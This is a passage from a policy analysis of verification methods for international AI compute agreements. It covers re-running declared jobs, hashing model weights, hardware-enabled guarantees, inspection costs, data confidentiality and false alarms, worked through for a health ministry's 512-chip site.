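Suppose each entry covers one chip-hour and a re-run always exposes a false entry. If false entries in the site's monthly log hide a training run of 10²³ FLOP, inspectors need to test 15 entries to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. For 10²² FLOP they need to test about 156, and for the adapter limit of 10²⁰ FLOP about 15,700. Two H100s could re-run 156 chip-hours in a little over three days, but 15,700 chip-hours would take 22 H100s all month. The real numbers would be higher, since a re-run may miss some false entries.

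Inference has an advantage here because inspectors can make it exactly repeatable. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. If a machine rounds to three significant digits at each step, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 when it adds from left to right but 1,010 when it adds the two fours first. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating inference exactly and think fairly simple measures, such as using whole numbers and recording random seeds, would remove them all. Inspectors would also have to re-run complete batches, because in some models the other questions in a batch affect how each question is processed.

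Training is harder than inference to repeat exactly, so inspectors may have to accept small differences when they re-run it. In the experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, random variation between honest runs was small compared with the signs of a false declaration, but few such experiments have been done. An inference log is therefore probably easier to audit than a training log. Inspectors need to re-run declared jobs to check that they are genuine, and to count chip-hours to check that the log is complete.

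### Inspecting saved weights

Inspectors can check whether a model file has changed by using a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the entire file. In practice, changing even one weight produces a different hash. The provider records the hash when it supplies the model and recalculates it at each visit.

A different hash shows that the file has changed but not why. The ministry may have trained the model or only compressed it to fit on fewer chips. If the agreement allows compression, the inspector can compress the original in the same way and compare the results.

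Hashes work particularly well for registered adapters because the original model should never change. Inspectors can read an adapter's rank from the size of its matrices and repeat the declared training. Two H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could repeat the ministry's entire adapter job on clinical notes in about ten hours. For nightly updates, inspectors could pick a few nights at random, load the copy saved the night before each one, and repeat only those updates. Merging the adapter into the model would make these checks much harder, which is another reason to forbid it.

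Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body request saved copies of models only for runs above 10²² FLOP. An inference-only arrangement could extend this to smaller permitted jobs with little extra burden, because adapter files are small. Inspectors would still have to determine whether the recipient trained something it didn't register, which is harder.

### Guarantees built into hardware

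A secure device attached to the chip could detect unregistered jobs. In one design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. According to Scher and Thiergart, the processor could, for example, compare snapshots of the chip's memory with the declared job or stop the chip when its licence for a fixed amount of compute runs out. For an inference-only rule, monitoring the memory that holds the weights would make most sense, since inference never changes them.

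This approach could support any of the rules, but it has to work more reliably for some than for others. In *Part III* of a series on such hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that breaking rules on large-scale development would take many compromised chips, while breaking rules on fine-tuning would take only a few. They propose testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With ten compromised devices, the chance would fall to 1%.

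Security features inside the AI chip would give the clearest view of its work. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, and they note that in 2024 researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in related security technologies from Intel and AMD. Hardware faults often can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

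### How ready the methods are

Inspectors can also learn of violations through whistleblower programmes or interviews. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 529 to Llama 3. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret. The ministry's fine-tune might involve three engineers, and interviews would be much less reliable for jobs that small.

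The table gives the readiness each source claims. Most of these figures are estimates of how long development would take, not results from working systems.

| Method | Rules it can support | Claimed readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips on site | Limits on the number of chips | Under a year, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves | Limits on the number of chips | Under two years, according to Scher and Thiergart |
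| Checking chips' location remotely | Limits on the number of chips | Two to four years, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Limits on communication | Bans on the largest runs | Minor changes to existing technology, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Power sensors | Thresholds that are a large share of a site's compute | Unsolved technical problems, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Re-running declared jobs | Compute thresholds and registered adapters | Trusted clusters and more tests needed, according to Baker and colleagues |
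| Comparing saved weights | Registered adapters and bans on changing a known model | Hashing is a standard tool |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Potentially all | Under two years of development, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Security features inside the chip | Potentially all | Two to five years, according to Scher and colleagues |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Bans on large projects | Possible at short notice but of uncertain reliability, according to Baker and colleagues |

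Scher and Thiergart's hardware estimates, from November 2024, now look too optimistic. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security features inside chips and still expected development to take two to five years. In March 2026, MIRI still recommended secure chips and trusted computing infrastructure as research targets, but thought in-person inspections could begin almost immediately.

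A provider that signed an agreement now would therefore have to rely mainly on chip counts, cameras, network limits, file comparisons and interviews. Together, these could give reasonable confidence that a site of 512 chips had not completed a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but not much confidence that it had not trained an unregistered adapter.

### Confidentiality and cost

Inspections put the recipient's confidential data at risk, and a health ministry holds a lot of it. Inspectors need patients' questions to re-run a chatbot's work, and clinical notes to re-run an adapter's training. If those notes have to stay in the country, inspectors can't send them to a foreign data centre for checking.

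Baker and colleagues suggest a small trusted cluster. The inspectors supply and secure the chips, so they can trust the results, while the recipient controls everything that leaves the building. The cluster may report only whether a job passed. For the ministry, the cluster should be on the recipient's territory. Hardware that keeps data hidden during a test could also help. The UK AI Security Institute has used such technology to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

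Storing conversations for inspection is cheap. At roughly four bytes per token, the ministry's 5 billion tokens a day fill about 20 gigabytes, so a month's worth fits on the two-terabyte drive that Baker and colleagues price at $90. The problem is that thieves or a future government could misuse the stored conversations. Baker and colleagues propose keeping them for only a few days, storing them encrypted in the data owner's own jurisdiction, or letting inspectors choose a random sample and deleting the rest. The ministry could combine all three.

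Inspectors' visits may cost more than their equipment. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that rate, the 512 chips cost $16 million, and the 22 extra chips needed to audit the adapter limit would cost about $700,000. Scher and colleagues also cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Two such posts are a trivial expense for a site with 100,000 chips but a noticeable one for a site with 512, particularly if each side sends its own inspectors. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council's members would fund the inspecting body's regular budget. A provider of shared compute should similarly fund inspections, or the poorest recipients will pay the most per chip for them.

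### False accusations

Even an accurate check produces false alarms if inspectors use it often enough. If inspectors checked 50 recipients once a month, and honest recipients failed 1% of the time, there would be about six false alarms a year. If one recipient cheated that year and the inspectors caught it, six of the seven alarms would still be false.

Inspectors can reduce false alarms by tolerating more unexplained compute, but then they miss smaller runs. If they accept 5% unexplained compute at the 512-chip site, they can rule out a run of 10²³ FLOP within 30 days but not one of 10²² FLOP. Over a year, 5% adds up to 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 32 times the yearly budget suggested for nightly updates. Inspectors can't enforce that budget at this site through compute accounting, so they would have to rely on re-running, secure hardware or trust.

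Baker and colleagues recommend responding to unclear findings in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious machines more closely, and use more intrusive methods only if those steps fail. In extreme cases, they could order a pause while they investigate. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, so that a state cannot profit from a series of ambiguous violations. Such penalties may make sense between rival powers, but a ministry that loses part of its compute over an unproven suspicion may have to cut services to patients.

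MIRI's draft is harsher in that *Article VII* requires the operator to switch the chips off if inspectors decide their methods can't provide enough assurance, even if nobody suspects a violation. The version by Scher and colleagues also lists remote controls that would let the Executive Council disable chips when it can't verify compliance. Under either power, the ministry's clinics could lose service because someone else's sensors were inadequate.

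An inference-only arrangement could reduce that risk by reserving enough machines for essential services and running only approved models on them under close supervision. The ministry's chatbot needs about eight H100s at rated speed, or 20 at 40% of that speed, so inspectors could keep 20 running and pause the other 492. The agreement should also treat a recipient that refuses to explain a gap differently from one that tries and can't. Presuming guilt may be reasonable after a refusal, but an operator that has followed the rules and has inefficient software could be unable to explain a quarter of its chip-hours.
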